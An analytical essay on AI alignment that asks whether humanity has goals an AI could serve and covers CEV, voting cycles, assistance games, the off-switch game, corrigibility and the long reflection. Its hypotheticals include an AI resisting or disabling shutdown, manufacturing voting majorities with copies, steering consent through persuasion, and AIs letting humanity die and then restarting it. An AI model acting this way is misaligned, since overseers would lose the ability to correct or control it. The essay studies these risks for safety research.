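A company can want to open a factory in Poland even if most of its employees have never thought about it. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that this can be literally true. A group is an agent if it forms views about the world, has aims, and acts on them with reasonable consistency. It needs procedures for doing so, because its members' votes may not add up to a consistent set of views.

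Suppose a world council will build a giant sunshade in space if warming is dangerous and the shade is safe. Three regions vote.

| | Is warming dangerous? | Is the shade safe? | Build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Region B | Yes | No | No |
| Region C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each condition for building the shade, but a majority also votes against building it. The council needs a rule to act consistently. If it votes only on the two conditions and acts on the results, it will build the shade even though two of the three regions oppose it. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitude on a particular question can differ from that of most of its members, even though the group's attitudes ultimately depend on what its members think.

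On this reading, humanity has few goals at present. The United Nations General Assembly passes resolutions, but it can't make states follow most of them. Together, countries had eradicated smallpox by 1980, and they have also cooperated to protect the ozone layer. Humanity came close to acting as a group in those cases, but no lasting institution decides what humanity will do next.

A group agent can survive the replacement of all its members, as many universities have. It might even survive human extinction in a sense, if machines kept following its procedures. But an organisation with no human members seems more like something humanity founded than like humanity itself.

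### A fair process and humanity's potential

If humanity has no goals yet, people could create some by agreement. Someone would first have to choose the rules for reaching it, and everyone has a motive to choose rules that favour themselves. Yudkowsky suggests asking what advice you would give your enemies if they were about to build a powerful AI. He imagines cautious al-Qaeda terrorists who want an Islamic future. He would advise them not to trust their present views and to include the whole world when extrapolating people's views. They would want him to follow the same advice, since they could not expect him to include only Muslims.

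This works for people who admit that they could be badly wrong. Someone who is sure of her views may prefer to fight for control. The process can also be either real or imagined. In a real process, people have a chance to refuse the outcome. An AI can run an imagined one even after everyone is dead, but the result would depend on the AI's model of the participants, as with extrapolated volition.

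In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which depends on the futures that remain open to it. Extinction is the clearest case, but a tyranny that could never end would be another. Ord counts any new moral agents that humanity gives rise to as part of humanity, so beings very unlike us might fulfill its potential.

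Humanity's potential does not depend on what people want, so an AI would find it hard to corrupt through persuasion. For the same reason, potential is not a goal in the ordinary sense. A child may have the potential to be a great surgeon but want to keep bees. If her parents call surgery her goal, they are applying their own standard for a good life. An AI told to fulfil humanity's potential would need a similar standard, and could use it to overrule everyone alive.

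The table shows whether humanity would still have goals under each reading after each of the four outcomes.

| Reading | Extinction | Dependence | Induced wants | Transformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Only with a reference date and good records | Yes | Yes, but they include wants the AI created | Only with a rule for counting copies and merged minds |
| Overlap | Only if the AI can extrapolate the dead | Yes, if people still form views | Yes, but the AI may have caused the agreement | Only if very different minds still agree |
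| Group agent | Doubtful, even if machines follow its procedures | No, if its decisions have no effect | Yes, but the AI may have shaped them | Yes, if it admits the new members |
| Fair process | Only an imagined process | Only if people can refuse the result | Only if the AI's influence was fair | Yes, if changed people can take part |
| Potential | No, unless humanity has successors | Yes, if people could regain control | Yes, unless the wants lock in a bad future | Yes, if the changed beings count |

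### Who belongs to humanity

CEV would start with the people alive when the AI is built, and their volitions would determine whether to include others, such as chimpanzees, in the next round. Baum compares such decisions to extending the vote to women, which in the United States and elsewhere required a vote by men, so women had to wait until enough men agreed.

About a quarter of humanity is under 15. Most democracies don't let children vote because they are too immature, and hope that their parents will look after their interests. An AI could include children by predicting their adult views. But an infant's adult views would depend heavily on who raised her, so the prediction would partly reflect someone else's future decision about who that would be.

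People not yet born could vastly outnumber everyone alive, since the Earth may stay habitable for more than a billion years. They have no preferences that an AI could measure, so Baum suggests having a proxy speak for them. If each future person counted as much as a living one, the choice of proxy could matter more than the votes of everyone alive combined.

Deciding whose preferences count may settle in advance whether to create enhanced people, a question that those included were supposed to discuss. Baum cites a survey in which most Americans opposed several technologies for enhancing human abilities, so if only present people count, enhanced people may never exist. But if enhanced people count before they exist, their presumed wish to exist could outweigh the wishes of the living.

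Definitions of humanity's goals usually leave out the dead, which can reward murder. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, imagines a country that builds an AI to follow the values of everyone alive. A rival country then kills the first country's population, and the AI follows the rival's values. The killing may break laws against murder, but it is consistent with the rule for combining values. Baum adds that past genocides have had a similar effect. Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nature and future generations, and they would make up a larger share of humanity if others had not killed so many of them.

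Defining humanity's goals by the values people held on a date before the killing would include the victims' values. It would still exclude the values of people killed centuries earlier and of the descendants they never had.

### Creating a majority

An AI that can create people could change the majority without killing or persuading anyone. Suppose there are 10 billion people, of whom 6 billion want the remaining forests left alone and 4 billion want to clear them. Clearing them would be easier for the AI. It creates one digital person who agrees with the 4 billion and has a vote, then copies her so that the number of such people doubles every day. After 31 days, there are about 2.1 billion of them, and the vote is 6.1 billion to 6 billion for clearing the forests.

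Giving stronger preferences more weight makes this easier. If each copy cared ten times as much as an ordinary person, the AI would need only a little over 200 million copies, which would take 28 days to make.

A slower version needs no digital people. If the AI paid for childcare only in regions that wanted to clear the forests, the population there might grow by 2% a year while the population elsewhere stayed the same. Assuming that children counted from birth and shared their parents' view, the 4 billion would outnumber the 6 billion after about 21 years. Governments have used similar methods, and Baum mentions policies that encouraged births in one group and forced sterilisation on another.

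Rules against influencing people would not prevent this, because everyone in the original population still wants what they wanted before. The new people may also hold their views sincerely and have as much right to a say as anyone else. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes three options for a democracy, all of them unattractive. It can deny equal votes to digital people who are equivalent to humans, restrict who may create new people, or let political power go to whoever is willing and able to pay for the most copies.

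In one version of the first option, each voter shares her vote with any people she creates. Daniel and his nine copies would have a tenth of a vote each. In the example of the forests, all 2.1 billion copies together would have one vote, so the majority would not change. If the rule also applied to ordinary parents, a family with six children would have no more voting power than a childless neighbour, and each child would have less than one vote. The rule prevents an AI from manufacturing a majority, but it treats some people as less than equal because of how they came to exist.

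AI systems that are not copies of anyone most directly raise the question of who counts. Baum cites Hubbard, who would give legal standing to an AI that could interact in complex ways, was conscious of itself and could pursue the benefit of a group, and Yampolskiy, who thinks people should not build machines that would deserve standing. If people do build them, Baum thinks it would arguably be unjust to exclude them merely because they would win every vote, and compares this to white minority rule in South Africa. But including them could end human control as completely as a takeover would.

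### What people value and what institutions record

Even once we settle who counts as part of humanity, an AI learns about humanity mostly through institutions, which may misrepresent what people care about. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how someone's wish for meaningful connection is replaced by a count of daily active users, then by advertising views, then by quarterly revenue. An AI could serve its company perfectly and still make people lonelier. The paper therefore proposes aligning AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time.

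Some shared goals never appear in records of people's choices. In education, political pressure keeps attention on test scores, so voters and parents argue about how to raise them. They might all want schools to produce creative and well-rounded citizens, but nobody offers them that option. An AI that added up their votes would conclude that humanity's goal for education was higher scores.

Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use *thick models of value*, which represent what a value is for, how it relates to other values and why people hold it. For example, one group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another wants harmful posts removed to protect human dignity. Preference rankings leave out these reasons. Ordinary text can include them, but an instruction like "be helpful" is too vague to tell a chatbot what to do when a student asks for the answers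 to a take-home exam.

One existing method is *Moral Graph Elicitation*, developed by Klingefjord and colleagues. In an interview with a language model, participants discuss difficult cases, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. They describe what they would pay attention to when choosing a response, such as whether it is kind or supportive. People who disagree about whether the chatbot should recommend an abortion may agree about much of this. Asking for their preferences might reveal only the disagreement, and asking for their principles might produce slogans. Participants also judge whether one value improves on another in a particular case, and the method combines these judgements into a graph.

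This could reveal overlap that a vote would hide. In the cycle about the AI's first project, Group 3 might want to settle planets mainly so that humanity survives a disaster on Earth, and might accept deep shelters instead. It could also help after extinction, because an AI that knew why people wanted something could better judge what they would have wanted when circumstances changed. But some disagreements would remain even after everyone understood the reasons. Thick models also require someone to decide what counts as a value or an improvement, and people who reject the theory behind a model may reject its results. Edelman and colleagues say their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

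### Several requirements instead of one goal

Bostrom and colleagues begin with the loose aim of achieving humanity's potential for desirable development while being considerate to all beings whose interests are at stake. They ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change policy for people with many different values, rather than trying to turn this aim into one goal. For example, people might have reason to care more about equality in a world where machines do nearly all the work, however much or little they care about it now.

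The result is a list of requirements, or *desiderata*, under four headings: efficiency, allocation, population and process. One requirement is that everyone should benefit. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still share the risk of a disaster, so fairness requires that she also share the gains. Another requirement is that people should keep a reasonable amount of power over their own lives. The argument is that most people would rather be certain of controlling one life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten.

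Great wealth would make some compromises cheap. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its size when Bostrom and colleagues wrote, 5% of it could give everyone then alive $40,000 a year. A state that could end poverty with 0.1% of its income would need only slight generosity to do so. Bostrom and colleagues call this requirement *epsilon-magnanimity*, after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity. The idea applies to any value that is cheap to satisfy and that few people oppose for reasons other than cost.

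This makes the voting cycle less important. If the AI can restore land, extend life and settle planets all at once, the three groups don't have to agree on which comes first. It does not help with conflicts like the one over the forests, because an AI can't both clear a forest and leave it alone.

The list also includes requirements about how people decide. If a *super-persuader*, an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, were involved, people's consent would be almost no evidence that a deal was fair. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a person's agreement might count only if she had a capable AI adviser, or if an AI guardian approved the deal. This would help protect a fair process from wants induced by persuasion, though people would then depend on the guardian.

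The requirements can conflict. A government that acts quickly and decisively may have little time to consult people, and a limit on creating new people restricts someone's freedom. Bostrom and colleagues do not claim the list is complete, and they leave concrete policies to later work. They also aim to be fairly neutral between the views and interests of influential actors, so the list may leave out what matters to people with little influence. The list's advantage is that people can agree on some items without first agreeing on humanity's purpose.

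### If humanity has never had goals

A sceptic could say that looking for humanity's goals is misplaced because humanity has none. People took up farming, came to speak thousands of languages and warmed the climate because billions of them pursued their own aims, not because anybody decided that humanity should do these things. Even large agreements, such as the one to eradicate smallpox, were made between particular governments. On this view, "humanity wants to survive" is like "the audience wants to leave" when a theatre catches fire. Each person wants to get out, but they have no shared plan, and some may trample others to reach the door.

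The voting cycle supports the sceptic, since even perfect knowledge of what everyone wants may not reveal what the group wants. So does Baum's argument that each way of combining values gives a different answer. The best reply is that almost any method gives much the same answer to some questions. Very few people want a virus to kill everyone or a machine to torture them, and an AI could act on that without choosing a method. But this mostly gives the AI a list of things to avoid and leaves open what it should build across the galaxy.

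If the sceptic is right, an AI told to pursue humanity's goals would have to make most of them up or take them from its designers. The designers would do better to drop the phrase and name what they want to protect. That could include the goals of individuals, families, towns, churches and states, as well as the courts, treaties, markets and elections that let people who disagree live together without a common purpose. Dependence on AI would destroy much of this, even if humanity as a whole never had goals.

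The sceptic would also have a simpler account of extinction. The dead would have left behind many unfinished plans, some of which conflicted. A machine could complete a cathedral because its builders wanted that, or leave the site to the birds because the builders' neighbours wanted that, but it could not justify either choice by saying that humanity had wanted it.

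## Leaving the decision to later people

If humanity has no goals yet, an AI's designers could avoid setting a final goal and try to keep people able to choose one later. The AI would have to keep learning what people want and let them correct it. People would also need enough time, safety and power for their choice to matter.

### Learning what someone wants

In an *assistance game*, an AI helps someone without knowing at first what she wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on θ, which represents the human's goals and never changes. She knows θ, while the robot has only a range of guesses. If she wants coffee, the robot should learn that its goal is for her to have coffee, not to have coffee itself.

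In the paper's example, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ points and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thought only about her own turn, she would make two staples. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 points. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 points on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50 points. She therefore has a reason to teach the robot, and it has a reason to learn, although neither teaching nor learning earns points in itself.

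The robot can still misread her. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what an action reveals depends on the human's whole strategy. If she is thinking only about her own turn, making one of each means θ is exactly 0.5, but if she is teaching, θ could be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.55. Real goals are also much more varied than this. Most experiments before *AssistanceZero* (2025) allowed for about ten possible goals or fewer, while its environment had about 10⁴⁰⁰.

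### Why an uncertain AI might wait for permission

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same idea to explain why an AI might let people switch it off. In the paper's game, an AI with a plan can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait while a human decides whether to stop it.

Suppose the AI that runs Greta's town plans to replace the buses with driverless taxis. It estimates a 60% chance that the change will gain her 10 points and a 40% chance that it will lose her 10. Acting at once is worth 2 points on average, and switching itself off is worth zero. If Greta knows which case is true and will stop the plan only if it is bad, waiting for her decision is worth 6 points on average. The AI should therefore wait, and it has a reason not to disable its off switch.

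But Greta can make mistakes. Let p be the AI's confidence that the plan is good (at least 50%), and q the probability that Greta judges it correctly. Acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1) points, and waiting is worth 10(p + q − 1), so the AI should wait only if q is at least as high as p. If Greta is right 80% of the time, an AI that is 60% sure should let her decide, but one that is 95% sure should go ahead without her.

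The paper gives a more general formula for cases where the AI's beliefs about the plan's value follow a bell curve:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here Δ is the gain from waiting, μ is the AI's average estimate of the plan's value, and σ² measures the AI's uncertainty about that value. Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the AI's best guess. E[π′] measures how much her chance of allowing a plan rises with its value. If her decisions don't depend on the plan's value, E[π′] is zero and the AI gains nothing by waiting. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

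Designers could make the AI less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty also makes it less useful, especially when it has many options. The researchers also assume that the AI can learn about the plan only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

An AI that had already learned everything it could from watching people would gain nothing by asking them. AI safety researchers call this *fully updated deference*. It does little harm if the AI's conclusions are right, but if they are wrong, the AI may treat Greta's protests as her mistake. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a later result that even an AI with the right goals may resist shutdown if it or the human has private information.

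An AI that serves a whole town also faces the voting problems described earlier, and residents have a reason to exaggerate their preferences. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a version in which people first choose options for themselves, and the AI then maximises the sum of their rewards. Anyone who wants to mislead the AI has to choose something they like less, so people have less reason to lie.

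### When nobody can answer, or the AI has shaped the answer

Once only the robot is left to act, it can learn nothing more about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that it should then act on its average estimate. If the office worker's choice showed only that θ was between a third and two-thirds, and she then died, the robot would make 50 of each item on every later turn, even if she had wanted mostly staples.

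The behavior of an AI that asks permission depends heavily on how it treats silence. If silence counts as refusal, the machines that repair the cathedrals after humanity's extinction will stop at the first decision that needs approval. If it counts as consent, they will carry out every plan they announce. People could decide in advance how to treat silence, but they would then be setting a target for a world without people, which this approach was supposed to avoid.

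If people survive, the AI may learn to describe its plans so well that Greta always agrees. In the taxi example, waiting and acting immediately would then each be worth 2 points. The AI would have no reason to disable the switch, but no reason to protect it either. The system would look safe to an outsider because the AI would ask every time and Greta would always approve.

The game also cannot represent an AI that changes what she wants, because θ is fixed. If an AI built on this model persuaded Bob to love conspiracy theories, it would have to treat his requests for more as evidence that he had always wanted them. Asking people what they want therefore only partly protects against induced wants, and something else has to protect how they form their answers.

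### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. They wanted an AI that shuts down safely when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and builds the same behaviour into any new system it creates.

It is hard to make an AI accept shutdown by adjusting its rewards. Suppose an AI earns 100 points for finishing a bridge and none if someone presses its shutdown button first. It has a reason to block the button. If being shut down earns 120 points, it has a reason to get someone to press the button. If both outcomes earn 100 points, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. Soares and his co-authors found no proposal that met all their requirements.

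More recent work has made some progress. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a method for adding corrigibility to any goal, whereas the off-switch result requires an AI that is already trying to serve the human. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule against causing shutdown requests, because an AI that is about to cause a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to stop it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks an AI that is close enough to being corrigible may correct the small errors that remain, but *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that no result has settled whether he is right.

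Even a perfectly corrigible AI keeps options open only for whoever can correct it. If that is one company's directors, everyone else depends on them. A corrigible superintelligence would also be accepting limits it could overcome. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) suggests that it might accept them because people's trust helps it govern. That reason would weaken if the AI could govern just as well without their trust.

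### CEV as a first step

Yudkowsky calls CEV an *initial dynamic*, a procedure that works out what people would want in its place and can then replace itself with that. The replacement might be another AI, a constitution or a way of making laws. When an early reader asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead, he answered that CEV would give people breathing space to grow up.

He expects control to pass to people gradually. At first, people's votes have some influence, but the AI can set them aside if the voters would later be horrified by the result. As people become wiser, the difference between what they vote for and what they would want on reflection shrinks, until their votes can decide the outcome directly. Similarly, Fred's helper can ignore his request for box A because Fred has guessed wrong, but once Fred learns to check the boxes, the helper can do what he asks.

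This avoids setting a date for the handover, but it leaves the AI to judge when people are ready. The AI could also make votes match its predictions by persuading people to want what it predicted.

Yudkowsky would let the programmers switch the AI off before launch but not steer its conclusions, and eventually they would lose any special role. If people's volitions proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should fail "visibly and safely". A confident wrong answer would be harder to notice than a failure to find any answer, so he considered having a Last Judge check the outcome first.

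### The long reflection and viatopia

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have promoted a *long reflection*, a stable period in which people are safe from catastrophe and debate what the best society would be. In *The Precipice*, Ord places this period after humanity has made itself safe and before it tries to achieve its full potential. The people alive then would do the thinking themselves, whereas CEV would have an AI predict most of it.

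MacAskill now prefers a broader idea, *viatopia*, which he introduces in Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* A viatopia is an intermediate society that is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. The long reflection is one possible viatopia. He compares viatopia to a good education for a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do, or to high ground for lost travellers who need to see where they are.

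MacAskill argues against choosing a final destination because past utopias often look terrible to later generations, and ours probably would too. He also argues against solving only the most urgent problems one at a time, because this gives no way to decide between, for example, speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security. People with very different aims can still all use wealth, scientific knowledge, peace and a low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill would add conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as keeping many futures possible and holding debates in which better arguments tend to win.

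MacAskill's precise definition requires a viatopia to have at least half the expected value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If the best outcome is worth 100 points, a society with a 60% chance of reaching it and a 40% chance of extinction scores 60 and qualifies. The definition alone therefore allows a large risk of extinction, and it doesn't require people to make any of the decisions. The list of conditions, which MacAskill calls provisional, protects against both problems.

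He describes the long reflection and viatopia only in outline, so some of the entries in the table are inferences.

| | CEV as a first step | Long reflection | Viatopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds power meanwhile | An AI acting on people's extrapolated volitions | People, through institutions that someone still has to design | Perhaps shared institutions or many separate communities |
| What stays reversible | The procedure itself | The choice of a final form for society | As many possible futures as practical |
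| What ends the period | A successor takes over, or votes replace extrapolation | People agree well enough on what to aim for | Society reaches a near-best future, with no fixed test for this |
| How people would notice failure | The AI shuts down, or a Last Judge rejects the outcome | Critics point it out in open debate | Risks rise, options disappear or people stop reflecting |

All three proposals are weakest in the last row. A slow loss of influence might not set off any of these alarms, and people who had come to want what the AI offered would see nothing to report.

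### Would later people choose well?

Leaving the decision to later people does not guarantee that they will decide well. MacAskill (2025) argues in *Better Futures* that an excellent future is a narrow target and that later people are unlikely to home in on it by default.

He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and that, if it does, the future will be only 10% as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would then add 20% × 10% = 2% of the value of the best feasible future. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 80% × 90% = 72%, which is 36 times as much. The figures are illustrative, though close to his own views. He also admits that improving the future may be much harder than ensuring survival, so he doesn't conclude that improving it should come first.

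MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse compare a near-best future to an island that a ship is trying to reach. If the island is small, the ship needs good navigation, which stands for most people coming to hold the right moral view and acting on it. Or a few small boats might find the island, as when some people have the right view and bring about a near-best future by trading with everyone else.

Someone who doesn't believe in a right moral view can still use the argument. MacAskill suggests that she replace the right view with the preferences she would have after ideal reflection. But this brings back the problem that reflection may have several possible endpoints, so later people could all agree and still end up far from what she would have chosen.

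If he is right about the default, a waiting period has to make people better at choosing as well as give them more time. This may be why he wants advanced AI to be corrigible and also have good, reflective values. But someone has to choose those values before the reflection starts, so it would not start from a neutral position.

### Can people afford to wait, and can they stop waiting?

Competition could end a waiting period before it has achieved much. If one country spends fifty years debating what to do with superintelligence and its rival builds it within five years, the rival may settle the matter alone. A reader of MacAskill's essay also objected to his use of "we", arguing that most people are unwilling or unable to hold such a debate and that even thoughtful people disagree.

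In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov suggests that early AI systems might enforce a pause. Once they were somewhat smarter and saner than people, they could see that a superintelligence might not share their values either. One reader expected that they wouldn't enforce one, because AI systems may have no reason to be attached to the values they happen to have. If AI systems did enforce a pause, people would be dependent on them.

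Whoever enforces a pause needs enough power to stop anyone from breaking it, and may not want to give up that power afterwards. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* cites Roman dictators and modern emergency powers as examples of authority meant to be temporary that tended to expand and become normal when the conditions restraining it weakened.

MacAskill suggests making some commitments temporary, but someone must still choose what happens by default at the end date. Suppose countries agree to a ban on settling other star systems for 100 years. After that, just over a third of them could end the ban if renewing it takes a two-thirds vote, or keep it forever if ending it takes a two-thirds vote. Another of MacAskill's readers would welcome a society that never settles on a final answer. That might suit someone who fears a permanent mistake, but it would be hard on people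 whose lives depend on a decision.

It is also unclear whose reflection this would be. MacAskill thinks the reflection might not take long, since superintelligent systems could do much of the thinking. But if the systems did a thousand years of moral philosophy in a month, people could check very little of it. People would have to trust the conclusions or spend decades catching up.

One safeguard would be to let people live in many different communities, some without AI advisers, and move between them. MacAskill cites Nozick's version, in which nobody may impose their own utopia on others. He has also proposed something similar, hoping that the best societies would win out because people chose them. This arrangement would help people compare ways of life, but a community whose AI had taught its members never to want to leave would do very well in this competition, whether or not it was a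 good place to live.

### A small share of the universe

People might have all the time they want and still have little to decide about. Nesov thinks that if AI development continues on its present course, humanity will probably survive but lose nearly all the resources it could have had. AI systems would need to care about people only slightly to keep them alive and comfortable, because doing so would take so few resources. He compares this to humans discovering a civilisation of intelligent octopuses that they could save with very few resources.

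He estimates that humanity could otherwise reach about 4 billion galaxies. If AI systems left it a whole galaxy, far more than it has now, that would still be only one four-billionth of the total. People could live well there and hold a long reflection. But if they concluded that the universe should be full of music, or left wild, they could act on this only in their own galaxy. They would also have too little matter to grow into minds as powerful as the AI systems around them.

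Several readers doubted that people would get even this much. One called it a fragile equilibrium, because AI systems that cared slightly less about people would let humanity die out, while systems that cared slightly more would share power. Another argued that leaving Earth enough sunlight might take as small a share of a superintelligence's resources as a few dollars is of a billionaire's wealth, yet billionaires do not give everyone a few dollars. Others replied that people do spend money to preserve endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI civilisation's resources would be enough.

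In the discussion, Nesov also describes an option that would demand less of the AI systems. They could let everyone alive die, then restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives, with AI systems pretending to be human until the new people could carry on the culture. He says this would still preserve the future of humanity. It would be a strange way to leave the decision to later people, because AI would have shaped everything they knew from birth.

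Nesov therefore favours a long pause before anyone builds such systems. Even a delay of 1,000 years would be short compared with the future at stake. Critics worry that another disaster might strike during the pause, but he replies that nearly all the serious risks over that period come from people, and that a humanity able to maintain a pause could probably control those too. His argument depends on the pause lasting. A pause would also be a large sacrifice for people alive today, some of whom might have lived much longer with AI's help.

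### What people need to keep

Most of these safeguards are much easier to set up while AI systems still need people or can't yet overpower them. Nesov thinks this is when humanity can still gain a larger share of the universe. A promise made later would depend on the AI systems' goodwill.

Some choices would also be very hard to undo. If a company claims other star systems, or a government creates billions of digital voters, a later assembly may be unable to reverse that decision even if everyone in the original population agrees it was a mistake. MacAskill's suggestions for keeping options open include preventing autocracy, setting rules for space and slowing AI's rapid self-improvement.

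People also need a way to form and compare opinions without relying on the AI they are judging. It would help to have records of what people wanted before AI, several independent advisers, and some places where people make important decisions without advisers. None of these would show for certain which changes in what people want were legitimate, but they would give later people something to compare their own views with.

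Finally, people need to be able to stop the AI and manage without it. Greta's town could test this by switching the AI off for a month each year, with doctors and farmers ready to do its work. If the residents found each shutdown harder than the last, they would learn that they were losing the ability to choose, and they could still do something about it.
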